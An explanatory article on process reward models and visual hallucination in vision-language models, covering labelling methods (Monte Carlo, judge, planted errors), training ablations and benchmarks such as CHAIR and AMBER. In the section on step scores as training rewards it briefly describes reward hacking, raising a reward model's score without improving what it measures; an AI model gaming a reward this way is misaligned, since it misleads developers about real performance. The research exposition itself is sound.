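# Process reward models and hallucination in vision-language models

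## Vision-language models, hallucination and step-level rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and solve problems that include diagrams. Their fluent answers sometimes contain false statements about the image, which researchers call hallucinations. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step of an answer instead of giving the whole answer one score. Researchers first built PRMs for written mathematics and later adapted them to VLMs, partly hoping that step scores would reveal a misread image before later steps relied on it. A PRM might reduce hallucinations or increase the share of correct final answers, but neither result guarantees the other.

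### How an image becomes input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the sequence so far to compute the probability of every possible next token. It then adds one token to the sequence and repeats. A vision-language model (VLM) also has to turn pictures into vectors of the same kind.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of VLMs from Alibaba with the usual three parts. A vision encoder computes features for small patches of the image. A merger network compresses each 2×2 block of features into one "visual token" of the size that the language model takes as input. The language model then processes these visual tokens together with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the previous version, the image vectors enter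 the language model's context like the vectors of any other token.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square, and averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore summarises a square of 56×56 pixels. The language model gets all its information about the image from these 256 vectors, and nothing in the procedure forces the next word to agree with them.

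### Why the text drifts from the image

An invented case makes the trouble concrete. A geometry problem shows a solid cylinder with a radius of 3 cm and a height of 10 cm and asks for its volume. A VLM answers in four steps:

1. The cylinder has a radius of 3 cm and a height of 10 cm.
2. A cylindrical hole with a radius of 1 cm runs through it from top to bottom.
3. The full cylinder has a volume of 90π cm³ and the hole a volume of 10π cm³.
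4. The volume of the solid is 90π − 10π = 80π cm³.

The arithmetic contains no slip. But the figure shows no hole, and the right answer is 90π.

Such errors come partly from the language prior, the strong expectations a model learns in training about what usually goes with what. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable detail, such as the number of a rabbit's ears. The average counting accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. About 77% of the models' errors on altered images gave the usual count, a pattern that random miscounting would not produce. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Earlier, *Vision Language Models are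 Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found an average counting accuracy of only 17.05% on images such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe.

"Language prior" is a slightly misleading name for this, because recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the habitual answer. When Alzahrani's group replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results barely changed. Because the altered images are deliberately odd, the figures show how strongly the prior influences answers when it conflicts with the image, not how often models hallucinate in everyday use.

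Models rely more on the prior when their perception is weak. On the altered images, accuracy dropped from 69% when the right count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the vision backbone, the connecting network and the language model separately for sources of error, and proposed repairs for each problematic component. Some errors also have causes other than weak perception. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activations partly contained the evidence for the right count, and that the models gave less attention to the relevant region when they answered wrongly.

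The answer's own text is another influence, since a VLM computes each token from everything before it. Once step 2 mentions the hole, the hole is part of the input, just as the figure is, and the natural next step is to subtract its volume. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, argue that long answers make this worse because attention to the image declines as the text grows. The attention curve they plot comes from a single example. Better evidence is that showing the model the image again at intervals raised average accuracy by around 1.5% over ordinary reasoning.

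### Hallucinations and other errors

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines hallucination as a disagreement between the factual content of an image and the text that a model generates about it. The standard division has three forms, which *Hal-Eval* (2024) spells out:

- An object hallucination names something that is not in the image, whether the model invents an extra object or puts the wrong label on a real one.
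- An attribute hallucination gives a real object a wrong property, such as its colour, size or number.
- A relation hallucination misstates how real objects stand to each other, for instance which is on top or whether they touch.

The hole in the cylinder is an object hallucination. If the model had read the radius as 4 cm, that would be an attribute hallucination. Priors also contribute to relation hallucinations. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a chef, who is usually cooking in pictures and seldom driving a car. The boundaries between these types vary by paper. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) classifies actions as attributes, while *Hal-Eval* adds a fourth type for events.

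It helps to sort the faulty steps in a reasoned answer by cause. A perception error misreads the image, as in step 2. A reasoning error draws a wrong inference from correctly stated facts, such as 90π − 10π = 70π. A knowledge error states a false fact about the world, such as that a cylinder's volume is a third of its base times its height. Tian's group had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one VLM, Vision-R1, into these classes. Perception errors made up 55.23% and reasoning errors 33.05%, which leaves about 12% for knowledge errors. The exact shares deserve little weight because they describe one model's errors as classified by another model, but misreading the image was clearly a major source of error.

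Only one of the three classes, the perception error, is a hallucination about the image. A PRM that caught only arithmetic errors would raise accuracy without reducing hallucination. Papers do not always separate the two. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat higher scores on BLINK and MMStar, two sets of questions about images, as a sign of fewer hallucinations, although these scores count correct answers, not false statements. Work on text-only models also uses "hallucination" more broadly, to cover invented facts of any kind.

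### Scoring an answer, whole or in steps

The policy model is the VLM that generates the answers. A reward model scores those answers, selects among them or helps to train the policy model. In the example, the policy model wrote the four steps.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole answer. Its developers usually train it on many sampled answers, each with a label that records whether the final result matches the known solution. A PRM gives a score to each step, and its training data need a label for each step. With made-up scores between 0 and 1, a well-functioning pair would treat the cylinder like this:

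| Part of the answer | Status | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the dimensions | correct | 0.95 | |
| Step 2, the hole | not in the figure | 0.10 | |
| Step 3, the two volumes | follows from step 2 | 0.90 | |
| Step 4, the subtraction | follows from step 3 | 0.90 | |
| Whole answer, 80π | wrong | | 0.05 |

Both models reject the answer, but only the PRM locates the fault. The high scores for steps 3 and 4 depend on the labelling convention used in training. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, and a PRM trained that way would give both steps low scores.

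If the question instead asked whether the volume exceeds 200 cm³, the answer would be "yes" with the hole (about 251 cm³) or without it (about 283 cm³). An ORM trained on final answers would likely give this solution a high score. The PRM should still give step 2 a score of 0.10. This is the important case for hallucination, because checking only the final answer misses the false statement.

Uesato's group measured how often something similar happens in text. On grade-school word problems, they counted how many solutions with the right final answer had at least one wrong step. The lowest share for reinforcement learning directly on final answers was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Final-answer error was nearly the same under the two kinds of supervision (23.5% and 22.3% without reward models), so process supervision mainly improved the steps. The study also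 found that the predictions of its outcome-trained reward models agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels they had learned from, which blurs the contrast between ORMs and PRMs. The paper concedes that this effect may be peculiar to that dataset.

A value model predicts how well the rest of an answer will go from a given step, not whether the step is true. In the yes-or-no version of the problem, nearly every continuation from the imaginary hole ends in "yes", so a good value model would rate step 2 highly. Many PRMs for images learn from labels based on how continuations end, though the name "process reward model" doesn't make this distinction clear. Researchers also prompt general models, called judge models, to assess answers or steps without special training.

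### What the scores are for

Reward models are often used for inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers, without retraining it. In Best-of-N, the policy model writes N complete answers and the reward model's scores determine which one is selected. A PRM scores each step, so Best-of-N also needs a rule for combining those scores into one number, and the choice of rule can change which answer is selected. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores, *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest, and *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes the average. For the answer with the hole, these rules give 0.08, 0.10 and 0.71. Suppose a rival answer reads the figure correctly, but the PRM gives each of its four steps only 0.70. Its product is 0.24, and its minimum and average are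 both 0.70. The rival therefore wins under the product and the minimum but loses under the average.

Self-consistency, or majority voting, needs no reward model. The policy model answers several times, and the most common final result is selected. This removes scattered mistakes, but if most of the samples contain the same hole, the vote returns 80π. In *CounterCount*, errors concentrate on one habitual count, which suggests that samples often share a misreading when an image defies expectation.

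Guided decoding scores text while the model is still generating it. The policy model proposes several candidate continuations, a reward model or value model scores them, and the decoder keeps only the best. A good scorer could thus discard the hole before the policy model writes step 3. Uesato's group found that choosing after every step gave a final-answer error 1 to 2 percentage points higher than choosing among finished solutions.

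Step scores can also act as rewards in training, for instance within GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of its group. But a PRM is itself a learned model, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that it brings back the vulnerability to reward hacking that automatic answer checks had removed. Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

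### From text to images

Step-level rewards come from work on text-only mathematics. After the comparison by Uesato's group, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder dataset. On recent science and mathematics exams, their PRM picked a correct solution from 100 samples per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, but a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision also favoured them.

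Human labels are expensive, so Shao and colleagues replaced them with automatic ones, which credit a step according to whether sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. When choosing among 256 solutions from LLaMA2-70B on 500 MATH problems, their PRM reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for self-consistency. With DeepSeek-67B as the policy model, the lead shrank to less than two points. These results measure final-answer accuracy on text, not hallucination in images, but they are a large part of why people expected PRMs to help with the latter. In 2025, *VisualPRM* applied the automatic labelling method to image questions.

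A reward model that scores reasoning about images has to read the images correctly itself, a requirement that text-only work never had. It can score "90π − 10π = 80π" from the text alone, but to score "a hole runs through the cylinder" it needs the figure. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Grounding the Score*, in which the VisualPRM model rewarded a fluent step that assumed a "cylindrical hole" where there was none. They point out that a scorer that misreads the image can also penalise a true statement. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar error in robotics. A robot that was supposed to pull out a drawer failed to grasp the handle, and the drawer stayed shut, but Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, acting as the reward model, awarded 5 out of 5.

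These are single cases and give no error rate, but there is reason to expect the problem to recur because the scorer is usually a VLM too, sometimes one closely related to the policy model. Min and colleagues built both from Qwen2.5-VL, so the tendency that put the hole into the answer may also make it look plausible to the scorer. However, they note that images make part of the labelling easier. A claim about an object, a property or a position can be checked against the picture immediately, whereas in mathematics it can take several more lines to tell whether a step was sound.

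## How step-level reward models for images are trained

Wang and colleagues automatically labelled the about 2 million steps in VisualPRM's training set, because labelling them by hand would have taken a team of 13 some 220 working days. A team of that size had taken three days to label the 26,950 steps of their test set, VisualProcessBench. Later projects have filtered automatic labels, added other kinds of labels or replaced the automatic ones, partly because the automatic method can label a hallucinated step as correct.

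### Monte Carlo labels

A Monte Carlo label rates a step by how often sampled continuations from that step reach the right final answer. For their training set, VisualPRM400K, Wang's group proceeded as follows:

1. InternVL2.5, a family of openly available VLMs, wrote four solutions to each question about an image. The group divided every solution into at most 12 steps, merging steps where there were more.
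2. For each step, the model received the image, the question and the solution up to and including that step, and wrote 16 continuations.
3. A program compared the final answers of the continuations with the known answer and computed mc = correct completions / sampled completions.
4. A step with an mc above zero counted as correct, and a step with an mc of zero as incorrect.

The questions cover mathematics, science diagrams, charts, scanned documents and general image understanding. The dataset has about 400,000 solutions with an average of 5.6 steps each, so labeling them took roughly 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps are incorrect by this standard. The procedure judges each step only by the final answers its continuations reach, and never compares the step with the image.

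In the cylinder example, this often works. Once step 2 has introduced the imaginary hole, most continuations will subtract its volume and arrive at 80π. If all 16 do so, mc is zero and step 2 is labeled "incorrect", as it should be. But if even one continuation ignores the hole and answers 90π, step 2 is labeled "correct". If each continuation has a 5% chance of doing this, at least one of the 16 will do it 56% of the time.

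Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Suppose that after a misreading, each of the 16 continuations picks one of four options at random. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%, so the hallucinated step almost always counts as correct. In the yes-or-no version of the cylinder problem, the model doesn't need to guess, and mc is close to 1.

A sound step can also be counted as incorrect because all 16 continuations from it fail. If the question is so hard that each continuation succeeds only 2% of the time, this happens in 72% of cases.

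### Why a stricter threshold did not help

Wang and colleagues found that requiring more than one success, to guard against lucky guesses, made their PRM worse. With the threshold at zero, a policy model reached an average accuracy of 41.1% when the PRM selected its answers from eight candidates. Requiring an mc above 0.125 lowered this to 40.5%, and requiring more than 0.25 lowered it to 40.0%. The PRM also became worse at identifying faulty steps. Its macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, fell from 62.0 to 60.7 and then 60.2. These differences are small, but both measures fell each time the threshold rose.

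One of the dataset's published examples suggests a reason. The image is a scanned letter, and the task is to find the date it mentions. The solution opens with "To determine the date mentioned in the document, let's follow these steps". This sentence makes no claim about the letter that could be false, yet only one of its 16 continuations reached the accepted answer. It counts as correct with the threshold at zero but would count as incorrect under either stricter rule. An mc value depends on how hard the question is for InternVL2.5 as well as on the quality of the step, so a higher threshold labels many harmless steps in hard questions as negative examples.

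Requiring an mc above 0.25 also doesn't rule out guessing. It takes at least five correct answers out of 16, and choosing randomly among four options produces that many 37% of the time.

### Value labels, advantage labels and step scores

VisualPRM's labels are value-based, meaning they depend on how promising the solution looks after a step. The group also tested advantage-based labels, which depend on whether the step made the solution more or less promising. A step gets "+" if mc rose, "=" if it stayed the same and "−" if it fell.

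In principle, advantage labels suit hallucinations well. Suppose that 15 of 16 continuations from step 1 of the cylinder solution succeed, but only one of 16 from step 2. The value label for step 2 is still "correct" because mc is above zero, but the advantage label is "−" because the hole sharply reduced the chance of success.

Advantage labels are sensitive to sampling noise. In the letter example, the five steps had 1, 3, 2, 9 and 0 successful continuations. The third step is only the words "Steps broken down:", but an advantage label would mark it as harmful because it had one fewer successful continuation than the second. If the true success rate is 50%, an mc based on 16 samples has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such values has a standard error of about 18, so a small drop is very weak evidence that a step is harmful. With advantage labels,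 accuracy in the same best-of-eight selection was 37.4% instead of 41.1%, and macro-F1 was 55.0 instead of 62.0. Wang's group attributes the shortfall to this noise.

To train the PRM, the group arranged each solution as a conversation. The first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later turn adds one step. The model learns to answer each turn with "+" or "−". It was trained on all the steps, which worked slightly better than stopping at the first incorrect one (41.1% against 40.6% in selection).

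To score a new solution with the trained PRM, the developers place a "+" in every answer slot and use the probability that the model assigns to it as the step's score. This takes only one pass through the model, because it doesn't have to generate any text. In advantage-based models, the symbols "+", "=" and "−" have weights of 1, 0 and −1, and the score is the weighted sum of their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.5.

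A value-based score therefore estimates whether at least one of 16 InternVL2.5 continuations would reach the right answer, not whether the step is true.

### Judge labels with separate perception steps

A more direct approach is to have a capable VLM check the step itself. Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) did this for the VL-PRM300K dataset in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions per question, each with numbered steps that describe the image followed by numbered steps that reason about it. The group discarded solutions that broke this format. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then received the image, the question and the solution, and checked the steps in order for misreadings of the image and faulty inferences. It stopped at the first error, and the group dropped the remaining steps.

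Monte Carlo scores still played a smaller role, as a filter. The group again sampled 16 continuations per step, and removed 13,153 solutions in which o4-mini had accepted every step but the Monte Carlo labels disagreed. Solutions in which o4-mini had found an error stayed in the dataset regardless of their Monte Carlo labels.

The final set has about 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million steps, and 17% of the steps are incorrect. About 86% of the incorrect steps are perception errors and 14% are reasoning errors. Two features of the data inflate the 86% figure or limit how far it generalizes, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that VLMs fail mainly at perception.

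Most of the solutions come from RAVEN, a collection of abstract puzzles in which the solver picks the missing tile of a 3×3 grid of shapes. RAVEN accounts for 68% of the solutions and 88% of the incorrect steps, and the judge found an error in 97% of the valid RAVEN solutions. On VQAv2, whose questions are about ordinary photographs, there were just 2,478 errors, and only 59% of them were perception errors.

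The order of the steps also affects the 86% figure, which is a share of first errors. Each solution describes the image before it reasons, and labelling ends at the first error, so a solution that misreads the image and later draws a bad inference counts as one perception error and no reasoning error.

Ong's group fine-tuned two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on these labels. The training objective is cross-entropy, which for one step is

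loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the model's probability of "+". If p is 0.95, the loss is 0.05 for a step labelled correct but 3.0 for a step labelled incorrect. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

Training the PRMs on Monte Carlo labels alone made them worse at selecting answers, and they remained worse with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The judge and the Monte Carlo method agreed on only about 20% of the incorrect samples, so at least one of them is often wrong about where solutions fail. The selection results favour the judge, but they measure whether the final answers are correct, not whether the labels are.

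The second ablation left out the samples with perception errors. Average accuracy in answer selection fell by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the policy model and PRM size. The drops were mostly smaller for larger policy models. Since most errors in the dataset are perception errors, this ablation also removes most of the negative examples, so it doesn't isolate the value of perception labels. However, class balance by itself seems to matter little, because a smaller version of the dataset with equal numbers of flawed and flawless solutions gave no consistent improvement.

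A test of perception steps alone gives clearer evidence about hallucination. The group took correct descriptions of 1,000 puzzle images and had GPT-4.1 change one detail in each. The 7B model distinguished correct descriptions from altered ones with an F1 score of 70.3, compared with 56.3 for the VLM it was trained from. When trained without perception labels, the PRM scored 33.3 because it accepted nearly every description. A PRM can therefore learn to judge reasoning while rarely detecting misread images. The altered descriptions are artificial and the images are simple puzzles, so the scores are weak evidence of how PRMs would perform on photographs.

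### Hallucinations inserted on purpose

Developers who create an error themselves know where it is. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) combines such deliberate errors with Monte Carlo labels in URSA, a framework that covers only mathematics.

URSA's Monte Carlo part starts from about 553,000 wrong solutions by the team's own VLM, URSA-8B, and looks for the first faulty step in each. The procedure samples continuations from the middle step rather than from every step. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the procedure places the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It then repeats the test on that half, so a 12-step solution needs about four tests. For positive examples, the team added about 180,000 solutions with right final answers and labelled all their steps "True". This shortcut can mislabel hallucinations, since a solution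 that invents a hole but still correctly answers "yes" would have every step labelled "True".

The other part, the "Misinterpretation Insertion Engine", produced about 302,000 solutions with planted errors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did the work in three stages:

1. It described the mathematical content of the image in as much detail as possible.
2. It took an existing correct solution, picked out a condition that a reader might confuse, and replaced it with a similar or neighbouring one.
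3. It continued the reasoning from the false condition, and labelled every step from the insertion onwards as negative.

For the cylinder, it might replace the 3 cm radius with 10 cm, the height printed beside it, and then compute the volume from the wrong radius. Every step of the calculation would be labeled negative, even if the arithmetic were correct. In VL-PRM300K, by contrast, the steps after an error have no labels.

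The team trained a PRM from URSA-8B on the combined data, which it reports as about 1.1 million solutions. The model predicts whether each step is correct at a special token placed after that step, and the training objective is the same cross-entropy.

In the ablation, the team retrained the PRM without one of the two parts of its data and had it select answers from 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates. They used two policy models and three mathematics benchmarks. Leaving out the planted errors lowered accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.0 points. Leaving out the Monte Carlo data usually lowered it more. With URSA-8B and eight candidates, accuracy on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures, was 33.1% with both parts, 30.5% without the planted errors and 29.8% without the Monte Carlo data.

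So the two parts complement each other, at least for choosing answers. But removing either part also shrinks the training set, and the Monte Carlo part is more than twice as large as the other, so the comparison can't show which kind of label helps more per example. The ablation also doesn't establish whether the PRM became better at spotting natural hallucinations. The planted errors are confusions that Gemini produces when prompted for plausible ones, and VLMs may misread images in other ways, such as reporting the usual number of ears on an altered rabbit.

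### Weighting the training data

Some developers leave the labels as they are and change how much each one counts in training. *DreamPRM* (2025) observes that multimodal reasoning datasets differ greatly in quality, and that PRMs are often used on questions unlike those they were trained on. A dataset of easy or badly formed questions can dominate training merely because it is large.

DreamPRM gives each dataset, or domain, a weight and learns the weights by bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The lower level trains the PRM on the weighted sum of the losses from all the datasets. The upper level adjusts the weights to improve the trained PRM's performance on its eventual task. The paper reports that domain weighting outperformed other data selection methods and improved several policy models on mathematical and general reasoning benchmarks.

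One weight per dataset is too coarse, because a dataset usually contains both good and bad examples. Cao and Xie (2025), in *DreamPRM-1.5*, tested the limit of this approach by letting it use data from the test set, which would normally be cheating. Even then, the accuracy of the selected answers stayed clearly below pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidate answers is right. No selector can exceed that share. They concluded that the method had too few adjustable weights and gave every training example its own.

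This makes training harder to stabilise, so they kept the weights within fixed bounds, matched the pace of the two levels and started from a PRM that already had some training. With the new version, accuracy reached 84.6% on the validation set of MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images. That figure depends on the policy model as well as the PRM, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

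The choice between weighting domains and weighting individual examples matters for hallucination. Domain weights could reduce the influence of a dataset full of multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses spoil many Monte Carlo labels, but they can't single out one false label in an otherwise good dataset. Weights for individual examples could in principle suppress that label, but only if doing so improves the results that guide the upper level. Even a weight of zero only removes the false label and doesn't teach the PRM that the step was wrong.

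### Scorers that reason before they judge

The PRMs described so far output a number without writing anything first. The scorer in *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025), based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reads the image, the question and the complete solution, and writes a short analysis of the visual evidence and the likely first error. It then outputs a 0 or a 1 for each step, and the probability of 1 becomes the step score.

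The labels still come from VisualPRM400K, but Chen's group kept only the clearer ones. Steps with an mc of 0.125 or less count as incorrect, those with 0.75 or more count as correct, and those in between do not affect the training objective. By contrast, Wang and colleagues tried thresholds that forced every doubtful step into one of the two classes.

Training has two stages. For the first, a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the analyses. It was given the image, the solution and the reference answer, and it had to score every step. The group kept an analysis only if these scores matched all the clear Monte Carlo labels, and a second call to Kimi then shortened it to at most 180 words. This yielded 1,378 solutions with 5,592 usable step labels, about 35% of them negative. The scorer learned by imitation, with the loss weighted 2.0 for step labels and 0.5 for the analysis text so that the longer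 text would not dominate.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on another 40,000 solutions, which have no written analyses. The scorer evaluates each solution 16 times, and a program rewards each evaluation by how well it matches the Monte Carlo labels. Agreement with the labels makes up 92% of the reward, and correct format and moderate length make up the rest.

The agreement term relies on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, computed within each solution. If a solution has four steps and only the second is incorrect, a scorer that approves all four judges three correctly, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones, which average to 0.43. A small credit for judging the right number of steps raises the agreement term to 0.51, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluation. Approving every step therefore earns a low score, which is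 useful when most steps are correct.

The ablations use macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench:

| Version of the scorer | With written analysis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Before PRM training | 42.5 | |
| After imitation | 66.8 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 65.5 |

Writing the analysis improved the score by 5.1 points after the first stage and 3.7 after the second. The versions without the analysis also return all their judgments at once instead of one after another, so the difference may not come from the analysis alone. The base model's poor result shows that writing before judging is not enough without training on labelled steps. To check the second stage, Chen and colleagues continued ordinary supervised training on the same pool of 40,000 solutions. The score fell to 61.2, which suggests that the gain came from the reinforcement objective, not the additional data.

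Chen and colleagues call their method label-efficient because its first stage used 5,500 labels, while VisualPRM learned from 400,000 solutions and scored 62.2 on the same test. But the second stage uses another 165,001 step labels, all from the expensive pool that Wang's group had already built, and the underlying VLM is newer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison of data budgets. The analysis is also slower, taking about 2.1 seconds per solution compared with 0.4 for VisualPRM.

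Another mismatch is that the training prompts contain the reference answer and the test prompts do not. During training, the scorer can work backwards from the reference answer to find a step that explains why the solution's answer differs. In use, it has to detect the misreading from the image without that answer. It may still learn to do this, but the training setup doesn't require it.

### What each kind of label can catch

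The two versions of the cylinder problem, the volume question and the yes-or-no question, separate the label sources.

| Source of the label | Hole leads to a wrong answer | Hole leaves the answer right | Sound steps at risk of a negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo continuations | caught if no continuation recovers | missed | steps in questions too hard for the sampling model |
| Judge model | caught if the judge reads the figure correctly | caught under the same condition | true statements that the judge misreads |
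| Planted misreading | known in advance | known in advance | true statements made after the planted error |

Planted errors have the most reliable labels for the false statement itself, but they cover only the kinds of mistakes that the developers' model inserted. Judge labels can cover any statement in a natural solution, including one in an image description with no final answer to check. However, the judge, like any VLM that scores another, may misread images in the same ways as the policy model. Monte Carlo labels need no judge and work well for mistakes that reliably lead to a wrong answer, but they miss hallucinations that don't affect the final answer.

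Combining sources doesn't automatically remove that blind spot. Suppose a judge correctly marks the hole as false in the yes-or-no problem, while all 16 continuations answer "yes". VL-PRM300K keeps the solution and labels the hole as an error. The first stage of VRPRM retries because the judge disagrees with the Monte Carlo label, and eventually removes the solution. This filter protects the scorer from some bad labels, but it also discards cases that could teach the scorer to reject a harmless-looking hallucination.

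Such disagreements may be common. Kimi's evaluations passed the filter for 82.8% of the solutions whose steps were all clearly correct, but for only 46.8% of those with at least one clearly incorrect step, even after retries. Some evaluations were rejected for faulty formatting, so the gap doesn't reflect disagreement alone. Finding out how often the Monte Carlo label was wrong would require people to check a sample of these steps against the images, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

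## How hallucination about images is measured

An accuracy score can't show whether a PRM reduces hallucination, because a VLM can misdescribe an image and still reach the right answer. Researchers have built separate tests for hallucination, which differ mainly in whether the model has to describe an image freely, say whether a certain object is present, answer open questions, or answer the same question again after the image is altered. The best-known tests date from 2018 and 2023. Newer papers still use them, but the scores in the original papers are for models that are long out of date.

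### Free descriptions

CHAIR, or Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, counts absent objects in image captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, in two versions:

CHAIR per object = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Lower scores are better for both measures. To compute them, a program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to 80 kinds of object, so that "player" counts as a person. A rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The 80 kinds come from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects.

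The program treats an object as present if it appears either among those outlines or in a human-written caption of the image. Using only one source gave falsely high hallucination rates. For example, people say "table" for many pieces of furniture that MSCOCO's "dining table" label doesn't cover, and their captions often leave out objects that the outlines include.

Rohrbach's group also found an early case of a quality score and hallucination rising together. They trained a captioning model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human ones. Its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions that mentioned an object absent from the image also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

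CHAIR is also limited because it doesn't measure how many of the objects in an image a caption mentions. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen contains 16 objects from the list. One caption mentions only four of them, while another mentions 11 and adds a cat that isn't there. The first caption gets the better CHAIR score because it mentions no absent objects, even though it leaves out 12 that are present.

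| | Short caption | Long caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects named | 4 | 11 |
| Absent objects named | 0 | 1 |
| CHAIR per object | 0% | 8.3% |
| Counts as a hallucinated caption | no | yes |
| Share of the 16 objects named | 25% | 69% |

The short caption gets a perfect score even though it leaves out three quarters of the scene. The long caption scores 1/12 (8.3%), although it names almost three times as many real objects.

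The last row of the table is the measure that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) added in *AMBER*, a benchmark of 1,004 images. They call it Cover:

Cover = real objects mentioned / all annotated objects in the image

AMBER also reports the share of responses that contain any hallucinated object. For each image, annotators listed absent objects that they expected models to hallucinate. A fourth measure, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that are on this list. AMBER takes its images from a part of MSCOCO without public annotations and from a free photo site, to avoid testing models on their training data.

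The two papers' CHAIR scores aren't directly comparable. AMBER computes the ratio for each response and then averages the ratios, which gives 4.2% for the two kitchen captions. Pooling all the objects first gives 1/16, or 6.3%.

### Why short captions score well

Omissions cost nothing under CHAIR. A model that names one obvious object per image and stops can reach 0%.

Length affects the per-caption version even more. Suppose each mention of an object has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. A caption with four objects then has an 11% chance of containing a false one, and a caption with 12 objects has a 31% chance, even though the model is equally accurate per mention. In practice, later mentions may also be less reliable. AMBER found that hallucinated objects often appeared in the middle and later parts of responses from four models. When the responses were cut off at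 different points, the longer versions covered more of the image and contained more hallucinations.

The wording of the instruction can change the score. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five VLMs for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. With the second wording, LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and the share that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, which had the best scores, wrote about eight words per caption under both instructions.

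Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found an even larger effect in *Measuring the Measurers*, an audit of hallucination benchmarks. They changed only the prompt, from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." One version of InstructBLIP then wrote 10 words instead of 105, and its per-object CHAIR fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

A method that lowers CHAIR may therefore only have shortened the captions, and a reward model that scored shorter captions higher would get the same result. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall, the equivalent of AMBER's Cover, alongside CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives every model the same prompt for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens, which removes differences in prompt wording but doesn't make the captions equally long.

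The AMBER Score, the benchmark's headline number, leaves out Cover and so loses its correction to CHAIR. It averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 score from a separate set of yes-or-no questions. The choice of measure also affected the comparison between two models from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4V had a lower per-object CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and covered more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%), but more of its responses contained a hallucination (30.7% against 23.6%).

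### What CHAIR leaves out

CHAIR ignores every object outside its list. The AMBER paper found that GPT-4V tended to invent background elements such as the sky, the sun and clouds. None of these is among MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, so the original CHAIR would have missed them. AMBER's list has 337 objects, but the paper acknowledges that it may still overlook less common ones.

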